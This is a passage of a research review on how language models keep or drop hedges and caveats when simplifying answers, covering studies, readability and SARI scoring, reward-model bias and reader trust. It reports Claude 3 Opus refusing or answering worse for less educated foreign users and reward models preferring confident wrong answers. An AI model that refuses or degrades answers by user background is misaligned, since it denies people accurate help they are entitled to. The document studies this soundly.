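In many of these models, the most dependable signal of confidence is therefore whether a sentence contains a hedge at all. Replacing "it is likely that" with "maybe" in a simple explanation loses little information about the model's confidence, though a reader may hear a difference, while deleting the hedge loses much more.

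Models have trouble choosing the right words for uncertainty even when they don't have to work out their own confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, mostly small ones but also GPT-5.4, sets of 100 numbers that imitated a forecasting program's output. Each set clustered tightly or loosely around a probability, such as 0.85. The model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

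The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but their phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers. For example, a model might choose a stronger phrase for a lower probability. They did much worse at expressing the certainty of the forecast than the likelihood of the event. Their choices also depended on whether the forecast concerned cancer, floods or restaurants, although the task was the same. Giving the models the two summary figures, so that they had no statistics to work out, made them less sensitive to the topic but didn't fix the ordering.

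The result for certainty may be too harsh on the models. In the middle of the scale, the least certain forecasts varied by about seven percentage points around their average and the most certain by less than two. A person might reasonably call all of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalised a model for not using every phrase.

### Why an unhedged answer has little to lose

If a model's answer to an expert contains no hedge, simplifying that answer for a child can't remove one. Suppose a model is 55% confident that drug T works within two weeks. Its answer to a doctor is "onset of action occurs within two weeks", and its answer to a child is "it starts working in two weeks". If readers would take both sentences as 95% certain, both overstate the model's confidence by 40 points. A study that only compared the two answers would miss this, because the child's version sounds no surer than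 the doctor's.

This argument works best for short factual answers, which make up most of the tests above. A long answer to a specialist about a disputed treatment may well mention who took part in the trials and what nobody has tested. A version for beginners could leave out both, even if neither version used words like "probably". Decisiveness scores would miss this omission because they measure only how the included claims are worded.

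The newest models may also hedge more to begin with. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra weakened many claims when they asked it to make a paragraph withstand peer review. If it is equally cautious when it answers experts, it could drop more hedges when it answers beginners. None of the tests of ordinary answers described here included this model.

### Explanations for different levels of education

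*ELI-Why* used GPT-4 to write thousands of "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and kept 13,392. It then collected explanations meant for people who had finished elementary school, high school or graduate school. For 400 of the questions, human raters judged which level each explanation suited without knowing the intended level.

The raters' majority choice matched the intended level for 50% of GPT-4's explanations, while guessing among three levels would give about 33%. The researchers also searched websites for explanations at each level for 40 of the questions, and the raters' choice matched the intended level for 79% of those. Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to suit high-school readers, whatever level the prompt named. Asking for a simpler answer therefore doesn't guarantee one, and any effect of the audience on hedging could be small because the model hardly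 changed the answer.

In a second study, people judged how well explanations suited them, and the mismatch was worse for experts than for beginners. For participants with graduate degrees in physics, only 19% of the questions had an explanation that was both informative and written for their level.

Some features of GPT-4's answers did change steadily with the level:

| | Elementary school | High school | Graduate school |
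|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per explanation | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Explanations that describe a mechanism | 55% | 57% | 64% |

The explanations for the lowest level had about half as many sentences as those for graduates, which leaves less room for caveats. The explanations in the last row also make different claims. "Plants shed pollen to reproduce" gives a purpose, while "the tip of the anther dries out" gives a mechanism, and a model might be sure of one but not the other. If it hedged only in its answer to the graduate, it might have had good reason to leave the hedge out for the beginner.

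*ELI-Why* did not measure hedges, scope limits or stated confidence. It would also be a poor test of them, because the researchers removed specialised questions and many of the remaining ones have settled answers. The intended readers were all adults, even those with only an elementary education, so the results provide little evidence about children. The raters saw answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4.

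Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, used a finer scale to test newer models. They asked the models for five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, such as how to trap and control several nanoparticles at once. In the main test, the audiences ran from a college student to a senior researcher. A variant used a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert.

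Each model had to write all five versions from an expert's written report on the question, so the task is closer to summarising than to answering from its own knowledge. Panigrahi and August chose what to measure partly by interviewing 16 people who had tried an interface with a complexity slider. As those people moved the slider down, they wanted less jargon, less information and shorter answers. The researchers measured those three things but not caveats.

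The table gives results for the variant that started with a child. Each figure is the share of questions for which the measure rose at all four steps from child to expert.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 18% | 51% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27% | 36% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 46% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 80% | 41% | 94% |
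| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47% | 37% | 98% |

The models adjusted the amount of information to the reader, but not reliably. GPT-5.1's five versions were in the right order by amount of information 51% of the time. Panigrahi and August call this close to chance, but five texts in random order would be in the right order only once in 120 tries. Most models were most consistent at the first step, where the child's version contained less information than the teenager's for 82% to 92% of the questions.

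The researchers measured information by having a model count the separate facts in each version. A caveat such as "Nobody has tested this in living cells" would count as one fact, just as a finding would. The child's version usually had fewer facts, so it may well have lost some caveats, but it could also have kept the caveats and dropped technical details. All five versions came from the same report, so someone could check which of its caveats each version kept.

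Asking a chatbot for a simpler answer does not always produce a shorter one. *ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Google Bard, and Microsoft Bing to Improve Health Literacy* (2023) asked four chatbots to explain medical conditions, first without naming an audience and then "to a first grader". One chatbot's typical answer shrank from 161 words to 67, while another's grew from 234 to 260. Even the simplest of these answers read at about a seventh-grade level. The study measured only reading level and word count, and its chatbots are outdated.

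### When the model knows something about the person asking

Users can reveal their background without asking for a simple answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested how this affects the answer in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They placed short first-person biographies, which differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin, before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,000 were science exam questions from SciQ and 817 came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They tested 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 (8B).

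In one experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
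| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, especially those from Iran. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in this experiment, although it fell two to three points on SciQ with another set of biographies of less educated users. Llama's accuracy didn't track education level. It did badly on SciQ with every biography in the table, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so any extra text before the question may have lowered its accuracy.

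Claude also refused more often, but only for less educated foreign users. It declined to choose an answer for 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama refused no more often for less educated users than without a biography. Refusals counted as not correct, so they account for part of Claude's lower accuracy.

Some of Claude's refusals cited uncertainty. It told one less educated user, "I don't think I can provide a confident answer to this question", and gave the user's background as the reason. It answered the same question correctly for a more educated user and when given no biography. Claude therefore sounded less sure with the less educated user, though one might expect a simplified answer to sound surer. Its doubt came from the biography rather than the evidence, so it would mislead the user about how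 much is known.

The experiment can't show whether these models hedge less for beginners, because they were instructed to reply with only an answer choice and couldn't add a word like "probably". The biographies are also a weak substitute for real users. GPT-4 wrote most of them from prompts such as "very uneducated", and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to produce caricatures. However, they also tested some biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students and found no systematic difference.

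Later work supports the idea that a user's background can affect accuracy, but it doesn't repeat this test on newer models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo that found a general drop in performance when a model had personal information about the user, including when real ChatGPT users entered the questions. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) changed the wording of the questions instead of adding a biography. ChatGPT-5.2 correctly answered 85.7% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when they were in standard English, but between 69% and 74% when they imitated the English of Arabic, French, German and Japanese speakers. Some of that drop may be because the altered questions were harder to understand, regardless of the user's apparent background.

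A user's tone may matter more directly for uncertainty. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the user's words sounded anxious or the situation was more serious. This is the closest evidence that who is asking can change whether a model communicates uncertainty. But an anxious user isn't necessarily a beginner, and a model that doesn't explain a probability may still hedge.

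### Answers to children

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) come closest to changing only the audience. They wrote 500 questions that a child might ask and put them to 13 models in three versions. The first gave no sign that a child was asking. The second added details that implied a child, such as a mention of a parent or a school friend. The third kept the wording of the first but added an instruction that the model was "responding to a child aged 7–11".

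A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on safety, fit to the child's stage of development, emotional support, moral guidance and sensible limits. A separate experiment scored how well answers suited the child's country. The models clearly adapted their answers when the prompt indicated that a child was asking. Every model's average rose when the question implied a child, and rose again when the instruction stated the age. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 3.03 to 4.00 and then 4.76, and GPT-5 mini from 3.06 to 3.99 and then 4.87.

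None of these scores measures hedging. The safety score is higher for answers that avoid misleading content, but it also depends on avoiding harmful and sexually explicit content, so a safe, friendly answer to a child could score well even if it was badly overconfident. Only one of the ten question categories covered ordinary curiosity, such as why the sky is blue. The others covered topics such as bullying, self-harm and online privacy, where a clear instruction often matters more than a statement of doubt.

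The judge found factual errors in 3.4% of answers when nothing suggested a child, and in 7.6% when the question implied one. Simplifying could produce errors like these, but the questions had changed too. For example, one original question was "What happens if someone takes too much pain medicine?" In the version that implied a child, the child has seen a video recommending a whole cup of cough syrup as a cure for colds and asks whether to take a lot of it. That version concerns a different medicine and includes a false claim for the model to correct. Arif and colleagues found that factual errors were concentrated in questions about physical health.

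Comparing answers written for no stated audience with answers written for a stated age avoids this problem because the question stays the same. Scoring those answers for hedges would come close to the missing study, although the scorer would have to decide what counts as a hedge. "Ask a grown-up you trust" is good advice for a child who wants to take medicine alone, but as a reply to a question about the stars, it doesn't tell the child whether the answer is unknown or the model just hasn't given it.

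Experts on children may sometimes want less qualification. Arif and colleagues also trained their own model to answer children's questions. A child psychologist and another reviewer with training in psychology preferred its answers to those of a competing model, but suggested cutting "excessive conditional language" and giving clearer guidance about what to do. That phrase may refer more to advice full of "if" clauses than to hedged facts, but a developer who followed the suggestion carelessly could remove both.

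A model has even less room for caveats when it answers very young children. In *Towards a Child-Appropriate LLM for Child–Robot Conversation*, Rudenko, Norman and colleagues (2026) typed 51 questions into a chatbot they are developing for a kindergarten robot. The chatbot was instructed to give short answers that a six-year-old could understand. Its answers averaged 5.5 pieces of information, about twice what preschool children can usually hold in mind. A caveat would take up much of an answer limited to two or three pieces.

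Of the robot's answers, 13.7% consisted entirely of direct replies to the question, and 72.5% contained no direct reply at all. This indirectness is easy to confuse with uncertainty. Rudenko and colleagues give the example of a child who asks "Can you open the door?" and hears "I'm still learning how to do that!" The reply sounds modest, but the child has to work out that the answer is no. The study scored vocabulary, sentence structure, directness and relevance, but not whether an answer expressed doubt. It used two fairly small models, and an adult typed the questions.

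Some evidence suggests that children notice when people hedge. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) cites a 2001 experiment by Sabbagh and Baldwin in which children learned fewer new words from a speaker who hedged than from one who didn't. If children treat a model's answers the same way, leaving out "I think" could make them more likely to learn something the model was only guessing.

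## Why would simplifying remove uncertainty?

Researchers haven't established why language models lose uncertainty when they simplify or otherwise rewrite a text. The best evidence points to training on human preferences, because the reward models used in this training give hedged answers lower scores. But researchers have tested this on answers to questions, not on rewrites. Reading-ease targets and habits learned from popular science writing may also contribute. In the one test so far, a model's own belief in a claim seemed to matter little.

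### Reading-ease targets

Many developers check whether a text is simple with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. It depends only on the length of the sentences and the words:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The sentence "The drug may lower the risk of stroke, but the studies were small" has 13 words and 15 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × 15/13 − 15.59, or about 3.1. The table compares it with possible rewrites.

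| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may lower the risk of stroke, but the studies were small. | 13 | 1 | 15 | 3.1 |
| The drug lowers the risk of stroke. | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.6 |
| The drug may lower the risk of stroke. The studies were small. | 12 | 2 | 14 | 0.5 |
| The drug may lower the risk of stroke. | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.8 |
| The drug probably lowers the risk of stroke. | 8 | 1 | 11 | 3.8 |

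Deleting the hedge and the caveat lowers the reading grade by 2.5, while splitting the sentence lowers it slightly more and keeps both. A developer who looks only at the grade therefore has no reason to prefer the version without the uncertainty, but also can't tell that the uncertainty is gone.

Adding "may" to the bare claim raises the reading grade by 0.2, while adding "probably" raises it by 3.1, because "probably" has three syllables. Cochrane uses "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence and "may" for low-certainty evidence, so replacing "probably" with "may" to lower the grade would understate the evidence.

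These effects shrink in longer texts. A passage with 100 words, ten sentences and 150 syllables has a grade of 6.0. Adding "probably" raises the grade to 6.2, and adding "may" hardly changes it. Adding the sentence "The studies were small" lowers it to 5.7, because the new sentence is shorter than the others. The formula itself gives little reason to remove a short caveat.

A strict word limit is more likely than easier wording to remove uncertainty, because a caveat takes up space even when its words are simple. Checking reading level first when selecting prompts is also more likely to remove it. The developers of the Rads-Lit radiology tool selected their prompts this way but didn't test whether those prompts lost more uncertainty than the others, so this explanation is only plausible. Belem and colleagues found that simplifying radiology sentences usually changed certainty less often than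 paraphrasing them did, but they didn't set a target reading grade.

### What SARI leaves out

Researchers who build simplification systems often use another score, SARI, which compares a system's output with both the source and one or more simplifications written by people. It looks at single words and at runs of two, three and four words, and averages three parts:

SARI = (add + keep + delete) / 3

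The "add" part measures how well the output's new wording matches the new wording in the human version. The "keep" part does the same for wording kept from the source. The "delete" part is the share of the output's deletions that the human writer also made. Each part is scored from 0 to 100.

Suppose the source is "The drug probably reduces the risk of stroke", and the only human version is "The drug probably lowers the risk of stroke". Two systems might score as follows:

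| Output | Add | Keep | Delete | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug probably cuts the risk of stroke. | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| The drug lowers the risk of stroke. | 53 | 90 | 73 | 72 |

The output that drops "probably" scores higher. It loses some points for the deletion but gains more for using "lowers", the verb the human writer chose. The other output is just as simple and keeps "probably", but it gets no credit for "cuts". One reason to collect several human versions is that another might use "cuts", so this output would get credit for it.

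If the human writer had also dropped "probably", the output without it would score a perfect 100, and any system that kept the hedge would lose points. SARI therefore rewards preserving uncertainty only where the people who wrote the reference texts preserved it. Some of those writers were allowed to leave out complex sentences, as in the collection of medical abstracts described earlier.

Scores for overall similarity of meaning can also miss a change in certainty. When Belem and colleagues had models edit scientific findings to sound more certain, the typical edit changed only two words. A standard measure, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, gave the edited and original findings a median similarity score close to the maximum of 1. A developer who filtered out rewrites with low similarity scores would keep nearly all of these edits.

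All of this explains how a lost hedge could go unnoticed more than why a model drops it, because people who ask a chatbot for a simple explanation don't usually give it a target grade level or SARI score.

### Habits of human science writers

Models learn to write from human text, including a lot of popular science. If journalists and press officers regularly strengthen claims and omit caveats, a model asked for everyday language may do the same.

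There is good evidence that human writers strengthen claims. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 534 press releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature* with the original papers and with 582 news stories. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went beyond anything in the paper, whether or not the paper was right. In the sets of documents that contained advice, 23% of the press releases gave more direct advice than the paper did. Among press releases about correlational research, 21% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. An earlier study by the same group, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), found higher rates in university press releases, at 40% for advice and 33% for causal claims.

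Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases. In the 2016 study, 80% of news stories overstated cause and effect when the press release did, compared with 26% when it didn't. Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009), in *Lost in Translation?*, reached a similar conclusion from 23 press releases and 71 news stories about genetic research on cancer, smoking and obesity. They found missing qualifications and oversimplified terms such as "fat gene" in the press releases, and no clear trend toward more deterministic claims in the news.

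Sumner and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that some exaggeration happens by accident when people try to write more simply and directly, with fewer words per sentence. If so, people run into the same problem that reading-ease targets cause.

These studies mostly measured advice and causal claims, but *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) measured certainty. The researchers paired 800 findings from papers with reports of the same findings in news articles or tweets, and had people with degrees in the relevant fields rate on a four-point scale how certain each text sounded. The two ratings differed in 60% of pairs. The report sounded more certain than the paper in 33% of both the news and tweet pairs, so it must have sounded less certain in roughly 27%.

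The upward bias disappeared when the researchers merged the four ratings into "certain" and "uncertain". On that scale, 15% of the certain findings became uncertain in the report, and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain. The ratings were also noisy, with an average correlation of 0.44 between raters, so some of the apparent changes are probably just disagreement. Scope also changed, more often becoming broader than narrower. The news version was more general than the paper in 42.5% of pairs and less general in 28.5%, while 67.4% of tweets were more general.

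One of their examples shows why a single measure can mislead. A paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' unhealthy dieting. The published report said that parents who talk to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders. This widens the claim from fathers to parents and turns a correlation into a cause, but "could" makes it sound less certain. A model that learned from such writing might add hedges and still overstate the finding.

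### Caveats don't seem to cost news coverage

In the combined journal and university press releases that Sumner and colleagues analysed, caveats accompanied only 15% of explicit advice and 14% of causal or correlational claims. Writers may leave caveats out because they expect journalists to lose interest, but the data don't support this fear. Among press releases with advice, 48% of those with a caveat led to news stories, compared with 56% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those with causal or correlational claims, 63% of those with a caveat led to news stories, compared with 47% of those without.

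Journalists often passed on the caveats in press releases. News stories about causal or correlational claims included a caveat 46% of the time when the press release had one, and 10% of the time when it didn't. But texts with caveats were not more cautious overall, so a press release could exaggerate its main claim and still include a caveat further down.

Press releases with caveats might differ in other ways that interest journalists, so Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For about half of them, they proposed adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, unless the text already had one. For an observational study linking wine to cancer, for example, the statement would say that the study can't show whether wine was the cause. Of the press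 releases assigned to receive a statement, 53% gained news coverage, compared with 56% of the others.

The trial found no sign that including a statement reduced coverage, but it was a weak test because press offices rejected 45 of the 111 proposed statements and some press releases in the comparison group already contained one. When Adams and colleagues compared the press releases by their actual content, those with a statement had more coverage (66% against 52%), but that comparison was not randomised.

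Human writers can therefore keep caveats in popular science without obviously losing journalists' interest. Their habits can also change. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report that overstatements became less common after the earlier research. A model trained on newer press releases may learn a somewhat more careful style.

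### Do models copy this style?

Some evidence fits the idea that models learn how much to hedge from the kind of text they imitate. Ulmer and colleagues found that uncertainty markers are much more common in some kinds of text than in others, and that five commercial models used them differently depending on the subject and the conversation. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have learned confident wording from science journalism and ways to express degrees of doubt from radiology reports. This could explain why the models distorted certainty more when they rewrote science as news.

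Imitation alone doesn't explain the size of the effect. The models' news versions changed certainty roughly two to three times as often as the human versions when the same judge compared them with their sources. Human annotators in the study by Wührl and colleagues found changes in 60% of pairs, many from the same dataset, but they rated each text separately. The 60% figure can't show that journalists change certainty as often as the models do, because the models' rewrites were never rated that way.

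Models also express more certainty than the source when nobody asks for popular writing. They did so when paraphrasing scientific findings, even though academic writing is full of hedges. Hedging is also normal in radiology, yet certainty rose further with each new paraphrase. If models were only following the conventions of each kind of text, they should have kept more of the uncertainty in both cases.

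### Rewards for confident answers

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If the raters even mildly dislike hedging, the language model could learn to avoid it.

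*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT-3 models from different stages of training: a base model that had only learned to predict text, one trained on instructions, and one trained with RLHF. When answering questions, the first two used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF model used more expressions of certainty. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and fully trained versions. These models are now several generations old.

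The researchers then gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with answers that began in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with a phrase such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and those with a phrase such as "I think" scored −1.86. The usual way of training a reward model gives these numbers a meaning:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

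The gap between the plain and hedged averages is 5.89, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 99.7% that people prefer the plain answer. The human raters' preference was much weaker. In the datasets used to train this reward model, hedging phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may have turned a mild bias into a strong one, although short answers about capital cities are an unusual test for it.

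The raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with emphatic phrases like "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. Deleting "may" to simplify a sentence produces the kind of plain statement that raters preferred.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores. They added a high score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy better, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models also gave higher confidence scores after preference training than before.

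The same researchers provide the closest thing to causal evidence. They adjusted a reward model to reward high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones, then used it to train a language model. They trained another model on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy less well. Since the prompts were the same, the change in reward must have caused the difference. Reward can therefore alter how confident a model sounds, at least when it is asked for a number.

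### Reward models in 2026

The bias against doubt persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. For each question they wrote right and wrong answers in two forms, such as "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a good reward model should rank the four versions like this:

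right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over the wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. A language model trained with such a reward model would often earn a higher reward by guessing firmly than by admitting doubt.

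Reward models seem to penalize the hedging phrase itself. Fein and colleagues measured how each model's internal activity differed between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed that difference from the model's calculations. This reduced the bias in all five models. Afterwards, they tended to score direct wording higher on questions they could answer correctly and hedged wording higher on those they couldn't.

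Some newer reward models also penalise length. On mathematics problems, several were less likely to score a correct answer above an incorrect one when the correct answer was long-winded. Developers had trained these models to stop favouring long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A preference for short answers could lead a model to drop caveats even if it has no bias against hedging, as a word limit can.

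This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the other explanations, but none of these three studies tested simplification by giving a reward model a source text and two rewrites to choose between. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the model's own doubt about an answer, whereas the "may" in a source sentence like "the drug may lower the risk" expresses the researchers' doubt. A rater who can see the source might well prefer the rewrite that keeps the "may".

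Results from the most recent models are also hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that preference training teaches models to sound surer. When rewriting news, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini lowered certainty more often than they raised it, and GPT-6 Astra weakened many claims when asked to make a paragraph withstand peer review. Whatever their developers rewarded, these models did not learn a general habit of sounding surer. The reward models that the large companies use are private and may differ from the open ones that researchers can test.

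### Does the model believe the claim?

A model might also strengthen a claim because it has learned that the claim is true. If a source says that smoking "may" cause lung cancer, a model trained on plenty of information about smoking might write that it does cause it, even though the model's task is to rewrite the source rather than correct it.

Belem and colleagues tested whether the models' stated positions on scientific claims were related to how they changed the claims' certainty. They asked the models whether they supported or opposed each claim and how certain they were, and combined the answers into one score. They then compared that score with the size and direction of the change in certainty. The correlation was weak, with a Kendall's tau of about −0.1.

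Kendall's tau takes every possible pair of claims and checks whether the two measures put them in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of −0.1 means that about 45% of pairs were in the same order and 55% in the opposite order, which is a very weak negative relationship. If belief drove inflation, tau would be clearly positive, because the more strongly the models supported a claim, the more they would have strengthened it.

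The test is limited because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what influences its wording during a rewrite. Most published findings are also plausible, so the models may have supported nearly all of them, leaving little variation to compare. A mix of well-established, disputed and false claims would make a better test.

Familiarity with a claim could lead a model to drop uncertainty, even if belief in the claim doesn't. Belem and colleagues point out that a model's training data may repeat a general scientific claim many times, so the model may reproduce the usual wording, whereas it has no earlier knowledge of a particular patient's X-ray. This would fit the lower distortion in radiology. The scientific findings they used had all appeared in the news, so the training data might also have included confident news reports of them. Researchers could test this explanation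 with findings published after the model's training data ended. If familiarity causes the inflation, the inflation should be weaker for those findings.

### A comparison that could identify the cause

The evidence so far comes from different tasks. Studies of journalists measure human writing, tests of reward models use answers to questions, and the study of rewriting measured finished models whose training differed in many ways. Each explanation may be true of its own task and still not explain what happens to uncertainty when an AI simplifies a text.

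A direct comparison would give the same sentences, with the same request, to versions of one model saved at different stages of training. Several open models have such versions. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Possible cause | What the comparison should find |
|---|---|
| Reading-ease targets | Inflation rises as the requested grade falls, especially under a word limit |
| Learned style | The base model already inflates, and does so more for news than for paraphrases |
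| Preference training | Inflation rises sharply after preference training |
| Belief in the claim | Models strengthen claims they support and weaken claims they oppose |

Suppose the base model inflated the certainty of 15% of sentences, the instruction-trained version 17% and the preference-trained version 35%. Most of the inflation would then come from preference training. If the base model already inflated 33%, style learned in pretraining would be the better explanation. The causes could also combine, with the base model inflating some sentences and later training adding more.

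Researchers making this comparison would have to show the base model a few examples of rewriting, because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Those examples could teach it to keep or drop hedges, so every version should see the same ones, and the researchers should repeat the test with different sets. They would also have to compare rewrites of similar length, because a later version might drop caveats only because it writes less.

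Even if models dropped uncertainty much more often after preference training, that wouldn't show which preference was responsible, since raters might have rewarded brevity, fluency or plain assertions. To isolate the effect of rewarding plain assertions, researchers could train two copies of the same model with rewards that differ only in how they score hedging, as Leng and colleagues did for stated confidence, then ask both to simplify the same texts.

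## How do lay readers respond to uncertainty, and when may it be left out?

In experiments, stating uncertainty rarely lowered trust in the person or organisation that stated it, although a vague caveat can lower trust in the claim itself. Writers who leave uncertainty out often say they would otherwise lose lay readers' trust, but that worry is mostly wrong. They also often say that caveats confuse lay readers. There is less evidence about confusion, and readers do sometimes miss or misread a caveat. A better reason to omit a qualifier is that it would not change what the reader believes about the main point or decides to do.

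### A range costs less trust than a vague warning

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, with 5,780 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some participants saw only that figure, and others also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

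On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague warning. Chance could explain the small drop for the range. Trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

Later experiments varied the topic, the wording and the amount of uncertainty. The researchers combined the four online experiments using Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two groups relative to how much individual ratings vary:

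*d* = (average with uncertainty − average without) / standard deviation

| Effect of adding uncertainty | Numerical range | Vague warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.55 means that a random person who saw the plain number would trust it more than a random person who saw the warning about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. For people who saw a range instead of the warning, the figure is 54% for trust in the number and 51% for trust in its source.

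An uncertain number deserves less trust, so an honest writer should want readers to lose some trust in it. But the vague warning seems to lower trust too much. In the first experiment, the warning and the range described the same uncertainty, about 5% either way for unemployment, but the warning lowered trust in the number nearly five times as much. Readers who learn only that a figure could be "somewhat" different have to guess how different, and may imagine a much bigger error.

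The researchers also ran a test in a live story on the BBC News website. Some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and others saw the estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain. Neither the word "estimated" nor the range changed trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

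*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 10,519 participants in 12 countries, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague warning of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The warning also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on it. In a second study, which gave 2,309 British adults figures for daily deaths, only the warning lowered trust in the number, and neither the warning nor the range changed trust in the source.

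The warning in these experiments was both verbal and vague, and the experiments can't separate the two effects, so they don't show that words always reduce trust more than numbers do. A caveat can also state the exact limit, as "in 120 adults over 12 weeks" does. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which words such as "may" and "possibly" didn't affect a statement's credibility but made it seem more complex.

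### Do readers take in the uncertainty?

Readers may keep trusting a number with a range partly because they hardly register the range. The range for hospital care ran up to twice the estimate, yet it made the number seem only 0.17 points more uncertain on a seven-point scale. In the British study, adding a range didn't make the death figures seem any more uncertain. In the second experiment on unemployment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range and found no clear change in how uncertain the number seemed. Readers may therefore not use the accurate information in a range unless the text also explains it, for example by adding that "the real figure could be twice as high".

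Adding only the word "estimated" had even less effect. In the third experiment, people who read "an estimated 116,000" considered the figure no more uncertain than did people who read "116,000". An AI-written explanation that kept "estimated" as its only hedge would convey little doubt to readers.

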